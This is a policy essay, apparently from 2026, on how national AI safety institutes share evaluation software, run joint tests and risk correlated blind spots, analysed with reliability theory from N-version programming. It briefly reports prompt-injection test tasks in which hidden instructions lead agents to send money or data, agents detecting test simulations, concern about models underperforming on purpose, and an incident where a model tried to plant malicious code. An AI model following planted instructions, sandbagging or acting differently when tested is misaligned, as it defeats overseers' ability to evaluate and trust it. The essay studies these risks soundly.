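The British institute released Inspect, its evaluation software, to the public in May 2024. More than 240 people have contributed to it, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models, tried Inspect for three months, gave up its own software and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, which it also helps to develop.

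These figures do not show how many institutes use Inspect. UK AISI says other government institutions have adopted it but does not name them, and contributors are not the same as users. Still, Apollo's decision is a clear case of convergence in software. The drawback is that Apollo no longer maintains a separate program in which to repeat a British test.

In 2026 UK AISI added the Engineering Playbook, which describes the rest of the infrastructure a large evaluation needs. Its five parts cover running the tests, isolating untrusted code, connecting to the companies that provide models, giving researchers a place to work, and hosting very large models on supercomputers. UK AISI suggests that other organisations could use it as a pattern for "building their own AISI". A government that did so would save a great deal of work, but it would also inherit British choices about how to host models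 and connect to them. Faults in hosting or connection can change a score even when the test itself contains no error.

Singapore's Moonshot has the same basic purpose as Inspect. Several of the Network's joint tests ran on Moonshot, which is the best public evidence that institutes use it. The members always name the two programs together in their guidance, so they have not chosen between them, and institutes can still check one against the other.

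### Three joint tests

The Network has published three joint tests, and the last of them had two separate strands.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025: leaks and fraud | Agent test, July 2025: cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |
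| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | One closed and one open model, unnamed | Two open models, unnamed |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language, from three public datasets | 156 tasks per language, mostly from seven public benchmarks | Two public benchmarks |
| Languages | Fourteen, in one of the benchmarks | Ten | Nine | Not compared |
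| Judge models | None reported | One, checked by people | Two, checked by people | None reported |

The pilot gives the best evidence for the value of separate methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how three institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, but Singapore got a score of 89.9 percent, the UK 94.8 and the US 96.4. The teams exchanged code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its answers in different ways. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

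If all three had used Singapore's original setup, they would have agreed on about 90 percent, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the fault.

On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 in the UK's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US's. This time the scores differed mainly because of elicitation. The American team let the model reason step by step and spent longer improving its prompts, while the others gave basic instructions. The institutes concluded that it helps to report a range of scores for different approaches.

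Only the American institute ran the pilot's language benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had given it examples of reasoning in English throughout. The members thought native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two models in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Singapore ran both models in every language on Moonshot, and a third model judged the answers. Staff at the other institutes then marked the answers in the languages they knew. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Japan and the UK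 as joint leaders of the exercise, but Singapore did most of the testing.

Human graders judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though English did worse than some other languages on privacy. The results come from a single run in each language, so small differences mean little.

The judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15 percent of the Telugu and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin. They disagreed most often when the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the model explained what the sample would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the human marker considered it encouragement.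 Without human markers, one judge's tendency to accept such answers would have raised the models' scores in many languages at once.

Canada's institute found a different fault while marking the Cantonese answers. Some prompts tested whether a model would help infringe copyright, and one involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada, so a helpful answer was no longer a failure. An institute that borrows test items may therefore end up grading models by another country's law.

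*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent test, in which agents could use mock tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were explicit requests for fraud. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. In a third group, the request was vague or carried a risk that the user had not noticed. For example, an agent might have to email one of two people with the same name, and the safe response was to ask which one.

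The average pass rate was about 46 percent for the larger model and 23 percent for the smaller one. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent could fail an innocent task by using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. Seah and colleagues also saw signs that the agents had detected the simulation, at least twice with the larger model and five times with the smaller one in English. They attribute much of this to unrealistic tools, and every institute that reused those tools would have the same problem.

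The judges did worse than in the language test. One disagreed with people in about 23 percent of cases on average and the other in about 28 percent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Both were too lenient in most languages. Their worst languages were Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, while the judge in the language test did worst in Japanese. The exercises used different tasks and tested different models, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an institute would be unwise to trust a judge in one kind of test because it did well in another.

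France and South Korea ran their own experiments as well as marking Singapore's results. France noticed that the judge's instructions included identifying the type of task, which the testers already knew. It wrote simpler instructions and tried them with another model. South Korea changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on the larger model. It also compared models of different sizes. Larger ones were generally safer, but one did worse than its smaller version on fraud, and the Korean team suspected that the judge had mislabelled some of the results.

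In the cybersecurity strand, the British, European and Australian teams began with the same settings and then varied them. Each agent had ten attempts at a task and up to 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt. Doubling this allowance produced almost no additional successes. Raising the temperature made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other, so UK AISI recommends choosing such settings separately for each model. This is an argument against fixing them internationally, since a setting that works well for one model may lead testers to underestimate another.

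The teams also found faults in the virtual machines, the simulated computers on which the agents worked. The agents ran into these faults in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The agents could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were. Comparing scores between institutes would not reveal a fault present in every institute's copy, and UK AISI advises testers to examine the environments and transcripts directly.

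The exercises became larger but less independent. In the pilot, three institutes wrote their own test code and used two programs. In the language test and the strand on leaks and fraud, Singapore ran the main test on Moonshot and sent the other institutes its results, an annotation guide and a tool for calculating the scores. This arrangement let institutes with few engineers contribute their knowledge of language and culture. The repeated runs in Japan and Australia and the French and Korean variations offered some protection against a fault in Singapore's set-up. The American centre took no part in the later exercises, so the country with the most influence on the written guidance has taken little part in the joint testing since 2024.

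### Pressures at work and gaps in the evidence

There is little sign that any government has forced a method on another. The Network has no power to do so, and the American centre's talk of national interests does not prove that it pressured anyone. There is clearer evidence of dependence, because some institutes worked from Singapore's tests and results.

Members have copied existing work, but often simply to save effort. Apollo said that Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. The Network seems to have used the American draft for a similar reason, since it needed to write a guidance document and a detailed text was already available.

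There is better evidence that the members learned from experience, because they made two changes that mere imitators would have had no reason to make. They used one judge in the language test and two in the later agent test. They also began to keep the judges' verdicts separate from the human markers' sheets, because participants had pointed out that seeing a verdict might influence the markers.

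The influence of a shared profession is visible in the bibliography of the Network's guidance, where one researcher wrote or co-wrote seven of the 27 works. This is not surprising in a young field, and those works may well be the best available, but a small group of people has clearly shaped what ten governments regard as good practice.

There is good evidence about the institutes' written protocols and joint tests, but much less about what each institute does on its own. The Network's papers show only that members disagree about whether every test needs a threat model. The institutes could still have similar private lists of threat models. The joint tests used mainly public test items, so they provide little evidence about the secret items that institutes may use for biological or cyber threats.

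Suppliers are the hardest layer to study because most of the evidence is missing. Australia's industry department is unusually open, naming five outside organisations that supplied researchers for the language test, including a university institute and a security company. All five are Australian or work with Australia's institute. But the Network withheld the names of the two models used as judges in the agent test, for example, so outsiders cannot tell whether institutes also rely on those models in their own work.

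## What keeps the institutes' methods apart?

The institutes' tests stay different mainly because each institute answers to its own government. Limited access to models and official secrecy also divide the institutes, but less usefully, because an institute without access to a model can't test it, and a secret method may be the same as everyone else's.

### Different mandates

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. Ministers said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a joint team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The institute kept its research on loss of control.

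The American centre changed direction four months later. The Commerce Department wanted it to write voluntary standards with industry and to concentrate on risks it could demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also had to look for foreign influence in rivals' models. That autumn the centre tested the skills and security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also measured how often they repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, which none of the Network's joint tests had covered.

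Singapore and Japan have put more effort into the products that organisations build with AI models. In 2025 Singapore paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI, including a hospital and a bank, with 16 firms that tested each organisation's application, not just the model inside it. Singapore had earlier recruited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in chatbots' answers. Japan's 2024 guide to evaluation lists ten things to examine, including explainability and data quality, which would hardly matter in a test for knowledge of weapons.

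The European AI Office enforces a law, so its influence comes mainly through what developers have to do. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four dangers:

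- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

They must make a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. With some exceptions, they must also bring in independent outside evaluators. The Code lets them choose their methods, from question sets to red-teaming and human-uplift studies, and does not fix the number of attempts.

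These duties currently make the EU different from the other members. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code, so the duties could later spread European methods abroad, much as California's exhaust limits spread to other states.

The mandates also differ more in their secondary concerns than in their main ones. Britain, the US and the EU all rank cyberattacks and biological weapons among their top concerns, so some of the best-equipped testers could still miss the same dangers in those areas. This partly contradicts the prediction that each of the ten governments would keep a different threat model.

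### Access by consent

An institute also needs a model to test. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to demand one, and that only legislation could give it that power. The institute depends on the goodwill of developers, most of them American, who have to stay on good terms with their own government.

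In 2026 the US government grew more interested in who could use new models. In May it had voluntary testing agreements with five leading developers. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from 2024 and had been revised, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An export control order later led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, Gold reported in CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. In June the White House asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

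In September, Anthropic did not give the British institute access to Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had left it out of pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The likely reason, which Politico reported on 24 September, is that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico relied on an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It is therefore fairly certain that the White House made the request, but its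 exact terms are not public.

The American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is compatible with Britain's earlier access if American agencies had finished sooner on previous models. The dispute in these accounts was about who should get access first, and nobody objected to how the British institute tests.

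The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably lasted more than a month, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September.

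Even the EU's legal powers might not have helped, because the AI Act covers models that a company places on the European market, and Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to some American organisations.

Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and test them without permission. The AI Security Institute used two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An institute without access to a closed model may therefore be able to study similar abilities in an open model within about half a year, but too late to warn anyone before the closed model's release.

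Restricted access to models limits the variety of tests institutes can run. An institute that can only send prompts and read the replies has few kinds of test to choose from. One that can also switch off a model's safeguards or examine its internal workings can try methods that others have not. If developers gave every institute the same narrow access, they would push them all towards the same tests.

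### The secret American test

President Trump ordered a new testing process for AI models on 2 June 2026. Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the models' cyber abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

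The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was complete, but released neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests assess models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so they do not address biological weapons or loss of control.

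Most other details come from people close to the talks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly asked for models that were almost ready to launch, not early versions. If American agencies use all 30 days on a nearly finished model, a foreign institute that has to wait for them must either delay the launch or test after it.

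The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry the US government, though the American centre and the British institute have both tested some of them.

The order gives the American centre a small part. Officials had to consult its parent agency, NIST, when they designed the process, but NIST is not among the bodies the NSA director must consult about which models qualify. The US therefore has two sets of methods. NIST's draft protocol is public and has shaped the Network's guidance. The classified benchmarks, which matter more for the strongest models, come from agencies outside the Network. Even if the ten members adopted identical protocols, the classified US benchmarks could still differ from them.

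### Auditors under the White House accord

Private auditors may soon add another set of methods. On 29 September, while the restriction on Britain was still in force, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more critical and summarizes the terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves.

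The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed with Trump's AI task force to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They face no penalty for missing the deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, which credits the news site Semafor with the story. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for controls and reviews by company boards follow in January.

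The companies will thus choose their auditors before the standards are due. Six auditors with six approaches would add variety, but their findings might be impossible to compare. Few organisations have experience with the most advanced models, however, so several companies could hire the same auditor. Two of the obvious candidates, Apollo Research and METR, already build their tests on the British institute's software. The companies will also pay the auditors, who may hesitate to use a method that makes a client look worse than its rivals.

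### Does secrecy create variety?

Secrecy prevents institutes from copying each other's tests. If the NSA's staff wrote their benchmarks from scratch, they probably made different mistakes from testers who rely on public benchmarks. There are also good reasons to keep individual test items private.

But secret tests can have common origins. The people who wrote them may have started from the same public benchmarks, bought tasks from the same contractor or trained in the same laboratories. Some institutes also share software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, "including in the US", although they don't make clear whether the American government's centre is one of them. Institutes that use the same software can have the same bug even if they keep all their questions private.

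Secrecy also makes it harder to find such a bug. In the 2024 pilot, three institutes exchanged code and logs, which allowed Singapore to discover why its mathematics score was too low. The executive order lets officials share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but makes no provision for sharing them with other governments. Officials might still do so privately, as allies often do with intelligence, and the methods could then become more alike without any public sign.

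When institutes keep their methods secret, outsiders get less assurance from their results, even if the methods really are different. Take again two institutes that each miss a danger 20 percent of the time. Both miss it in 4 percent of cases if their errors are independent, and in 20 percent if their methods are identical. A minister who cannot see the methods, and thinks the two possibilities equally likely, has to assume a 12 percent risk that both institutes miss the danger. That is three times the risk the minister would assume if the errors were known to be independent.

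Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that Nolan quotes, objects more broadly that rules meant to protect the public do not work if only the technology companies know them. Publishing the list of dangers, the general procedure and the names of the software and judge models would address much of this criticism without revealing the questions. The American government withholds even the general procedure.

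### China and India

The greatest differences are outside the Network. China has no single equivalent of the British institute. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents them abroad as a counterpart to the institutes. Mandatory testing comes from the country's internet regulator, which requires a security assessment before a company offers many kinds of chatbot to the public.

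A technical standard of February 2024, TC260-003, explained how to carry out the assessment, and a national standard based on it followed in 2025. The 2024 text listed 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. Unlike the Network's guidance, it set numerical requirements. Testers needed a bank of at least 2,000 questions and had to draw at least 1,000 from it, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. A model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and could refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless questions.

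Chinese regulators and the American centre therefore both test for political content, but they would often grade the same answer in opposite ways. A model loses marks with the American centre if it repeats the Communist Party's account of a disputed event, but may fail the Chinese test if it contradicts that account. The tests reflect different threat models, but neither works as a check on the other, because the two governments disagree about what counts as a fault.

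Chinese researchers who study catastrophic dangers use methods much closer to Western ones. In 2025, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, began publishing comparisons of Chinese and Western models on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Its tests included the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions written by mostly American researchers. Chinese and Western evaluators can thus rely on the same questions, even though their governments have no agreement to share methods.

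India announced an institute in January 2025 and organised it as a network of universities and other partners. Its early projects included tools for detecting deepfakes, a study of gender bias in language models for farming, and software for attacking generative AI systems to find their weaknesses. These are mainly research projects, not a regular programme for testing new models, so we can infer little from them about how India would test an advanced model before its release. But they show that India is interested in harms that the best-funded institutes have largely left to others.

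### Independent checks and untested dangers

Different methods are most useful when testers use them to study the same danger. After Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real project during a British test in July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic each investigated why the model had not stayed within its limits. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent of the institute's. Anthropic has an interest in its model looking good, but readers can compare the two explanations and ask about any disagreement.

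When each institute examines a different danger, none of them checks another's work, but this can still be the better use of scarce money. Suppose a test catches a danger 80 percent of the time, and an institute can afford one more test. Testing for a danger that nobody has tested for cuts the chance of missing it from 100 percent to 20, a gain of 80 percentage points. Repeating another institute's test by an independent method cuts the chance of a miss from 20 percent to 4, a gain of 16 points. If both dangers are equally likely, the second check is the better choice only if its danger would do more than five times as much harm as the untested one. If the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second check gains only 8 points, and its danger would have to do more than ten times as much harm.

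The published priorities and tests suggest that institutes have gone much further with second checks for some dangers than for others.

| Danger | Examples of who covers it |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | UK; American centre; classified American process; developers under the EU Code; Concordia AI |
| Biological and chemical weapons | UK; American centre; developers under the EU Code; Concordia AI |
| Loss of control | UK; developers under the EU Code; Concordia AI |
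| Manipulation of people's beliefs | UK; developers under the EU Code |
| Unsafe answers in particular languages | Singapore, Japan and other members in the joint tests |
| Gender bias in tools for farmers | India |

Cyberattacks could well pass the five-times test, since a capable model can attack many systems at once. The classified American method is unknown, and other testers share software and public benchmarks, so there are fewer independent checks than the number of testers in the first row suggests. In the lower rows, a fault in one tester's method is more serious because few others are testing.

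## When do shared methods make testers miss the same thing?

Several institutes test whether models can help with cyberattacks. Each additional institute adds less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the others. Testers can make the same mistake because they share a faulty tool, such as a judge model, or because a danger is hard for anyone to find. Replacing the tool fixes the first problem, but even testers who share no tools or methods will tend to miss the same hard-to-find dangers.

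### Correlation and common causes

If two institutes each miss 20 percent of dangers and their errors are independent, the second misses 20 percent of the dangers the first missed. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5 instead, 12 percent of all dangers get past both institutes, so the second misses 60 percent of the dangers the first missed (0.12 ÷ 0.2).

We cannot tell from the correlation where the joint misses come from. Suppose both institutes use the same judge model, and for 2 percent of dangers it marks every harmful answer as harmless. Both institutes then miss those dangers, however good the rest of their work is. If each institute misses 20 percent of all dangers, the other 18 percentage points come from its own independent mistakes, which affect 18.4 percent of the remaining dangers. The chance that both miss a danger is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.184², or about 5.3 percent.

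Adding a third institute with the same judge lowers the share of dangers that every institute misses to 2.6 percent. With ten institutes the share is almost exactly 2 percent, and adding more can't bring it below 2 percent. If the ten institutes' errors were independent, they would all miss only about one danger in ten million.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, Rausand and Lundteigen explain that such failures matter because they can defeat redundancy, the practice of installing spare components in case one breaks. The simplest way to calculate them, the beta-factor model, attributes a fixed share, β, of each component's failures to causes that disable all the components at once and treats the rest as independent. In the example, β is 10 percent because the judge causes 2 of each institute's 20 percentage points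 of misses.

In the beta-factor model, a failure affects either one component or all of them, but a fault could easily be shared by only some institutes. If three of ten institutes used the faulty judge, the other seven could still catch what it missed.

Comparing institutes in pairs may not reveal a common cause. The faulty judge produces a correlation of only 0.08 between any two institutes, so an analyst who looked at pairs would think them nearly independent. That analyst would badly underestimate how often all ten miss the same danger, which happens with one danger in fifty. It is safer to ask directly which tools and suppliers the institutes share.

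### Dangers that are hard for everyone

Much of what researchers know about shared mistakes comes from software. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and a computer runs the versions together and uses the majority's answer. Engineers hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes, so the majority would almost never be wrong.

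*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why this hope was too optimistic. It gives the example of two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another, with each condition equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6²), rather than the 25 percent we would see if their results were independent. The difference arises because the condition affects both coins, even though neither coin influences the other.

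Two institutes can miss the same dangers because some dangers are harder to find than others, even if the institutes share no staff, software or test items. Suppose 90 percent of dangers are fairly easy to find and each institute misses 12 percent of them, while the other 10 percent are hard and each institute misses 92 percent of those. Each institute then misses 20 percent of all dangers, and 9.8 percent are missed by both (0.9 × 0.12² + 0.1 × 0.92²). If one institute has missed a danger, the chance that it is a hard one rises from 10 percent to 46 percent, and the chance that the other institute has missed it too rises from 20 percent to 49 percent.

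Eckhardt and Lee's result holds for any mixture of easy and hard cases. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen tester misses a particular danger. The chance that two testers both miss a randomly chosen danger is then

(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

In the example this is 0.04 + 0.0576. The variance is zero only if every danger is equally hard to find, which is very unlikely, so testers who work separately but in the same way should expect correlated errors. Even testers with a low average miss rate can have strongly correlated errors if they miss the same few dangers.

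The table gives the chance that every tester misses a danger, when each misses 20 percent of dangers on its own.

| Number of testers | Independent errors | A common cause blinds everyone 2% of the time | One danger in ten is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

Extra testers still help in the last column, but slowly, because each has only an 8 percent chance of finding a hard danger. They would not help with any danger that no current method could find, for example because the model recognised every kind of test and behaved well in it.

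Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many more versions of a program a designer would need because of such correlation. They imagined programs that each fail twice in ten thousand runs, and wanted a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if errors were independent, but it would take seventeen with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought plausible. They had no data on how much difficulty varied, so the seventeen is only an illustration.

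### An experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson barred the students from discussing the work with one another and accepted only programs that passed 200 random tests.

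Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further test cases. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Their figures imply that this would have happened about 126 times if the errors had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults they found involved more than one program. For instance, each program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. Some students checked whether the angle at one point was zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. These students had the same gaps in their geometry or their knowledge of computer arithmetic,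 even though they had not copied from one another.

Programmers with different backgrounds still made the same mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's first analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. This suggests that ten AI safety institutes could each write their own test from one threat model and still misunderstand it in the same way.

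The experiment could not have detected a mistake that all the programs made, because Knight and Leveson judged the answers against a 28th program. They had tested that program heavily, but if it shared a fault with the other 27, the wrong answer would have looked correct. They point out that such a fault would only strengthen their conclusion. An institute that checks its results against everyone else's has the same problem and even less reason to trust the reference.

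Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied that some of them had described it inaccurately. The programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the tenfold excess of joint failures may not apply elsewhere. The general result, that separately written programs tend to fail together, is more likely to hold. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that later experiments had similar results.

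Knight and Leveson's experiment also gave some support for using separate versions. They calculated how reliable every possible trio of programs would be if it decided by majority vote, and the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. But some single programs were more reliable than some trios. Separate work is therefore valuable on average, though it guarantees little about any particular group of testers.

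AI has made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, and people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). An institute could now have a model write ten versions of a test in an afternoon. But if the same model wrote all ten, they might contain the same errors.

### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

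Testers can do better by choosing methods that find different things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately work in different ways. Each method now has its own θ for each danger, and the chance that both miss a danger is

(mean θ of method A) × (mean θ of method B) + covariance of the two.

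The covariance is positive if the methods tend to miss the same dangers. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case both methods miss the same danger less often than they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose that 10 percent of dangers are hard for method A to detect and 10 percent are hard for method B, with the same miss rates as before. If the same dangers are hard for both, 9.8 percent of all dangers are missed by both methods. That figure falls to 6.6 percent if only half of the hard dangers are the same, and to 3.4 percent if none are, which is lower than the 4 percent for independent errors. Each method still misses 20 percent by itself, so all of the improvement comes from pairing methods that have fewer hard dangers in common.

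An experiment on railway signalling software gives some evidence that shared methods can make testers miss the same thing in practice. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used results from 63 computer science students who looked for faults planted in two programs, eight in each. Of the students, 27 had learned to check the code by reading it and 36 to test the program by running it.

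In the second program, 94 percent of the testers missed one fault, but only 15 percent of the checkers did. Another fault got past 81 percent of the checkers and 28 percent of the testers. Littlewood and colleagues used the miss rates for all the faults to calculate how many faults different pairs would miss.

| Pair | Faults missed in program 1 | Faults missed in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
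| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if errors were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The testers did worse than the checkers on average, but adding a tester to a checker was still better than adding a second checker. In the second program, the mixed pair did better than it would have if the two methods' misses were independent. In the first program, it did slightly worse than that, because faults that were hard for one method tended to be slightly harder for the other. The students did not work in pairs, so these figures assume that partners would not have influenced each other. The sample of sixteen planted faults is also small.

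This study is closer to the institutes' situation than N-version programming is, because it concerns people looking for faults in one finished product. It suggests that institutes should choose methods according to which faults each one tends to miss. Two institutes that write the same multiple-choice questions in different programming languages have hardly varied their method. If one uses a question set and the other watches volunteers try a task with the model's help, they are more likely to miss different dangers.

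### When one shared method is better

Sharing can still be better if it produces a much better method. Suppose two institutes could either build separate tests that each miss 20 percent of dangers or combine their budgets to build one that misses only 10 percent. The separate tests would both miss the same 4 percent of dangers if their errors were independent, and the same 12 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The shared test misses fewer dangers when that correlation is above 0.375.

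In the example with easy and hard dangers, the correlation is 0.36, so the two choices are almost equal. The more institutes there are, the better the shared test has to be. In that example, 4.3 percent of dangers would get past all ten institutes if they tested separately, so they should not give up their own tests for a shared one that misses 10 percent.

Testers could also adopt the shared test and keep a different one beside it. A shared test that misses 10 percent of problems and a weaker one that misses 20 percent would together miss 2 percent if their errors are independent, and 8 percent if the correlation is 0.5. Either way, the weaker test is worth keeping if it costs little.

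The best choice also depends on which dangers are common. In the railway data, a quarter of the planted faults were in a kind of code where testers were good at finding faults and checkers were bad at it. Littlewood and colleagues used average miss rates for each kind of fault to calculate what would happen if that share were half. Two testers would miss 19.2 percent of faults and the mixed pair 19.4 percent, so mixing would have no benefit. Nobody knows the true mixture of dangers in future AI models, which is a reason to keep some variety as insurance, even if that means giving something up.

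Keeping teams apart can also make them miss mistakes. Littlewood and colleagues report in their review that Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 airliner because they would have limited communication between software and system engineers. Boeing relied on that communication to catch mistakes in the requirements (what the software was supposed to do). Airbus did use separate versions on its A320. A mistake in an institute's threat model is like a mistake in the requirements, and colleagues abroad may be the most likely to notice it.

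To know which choice is right, institutes would need to measure how strongly their misses are correlated, which is difficult. They would have to test models with known dangers, perhaps planted ones. To be 99 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of dangers escape everyone, they would need about 228 such cases, and in each case at least one institute would have to find the danger. Even then, they would learn little about dangers unlike the ones tested. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when failures must be extremely rare.

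### The cost in false alarms

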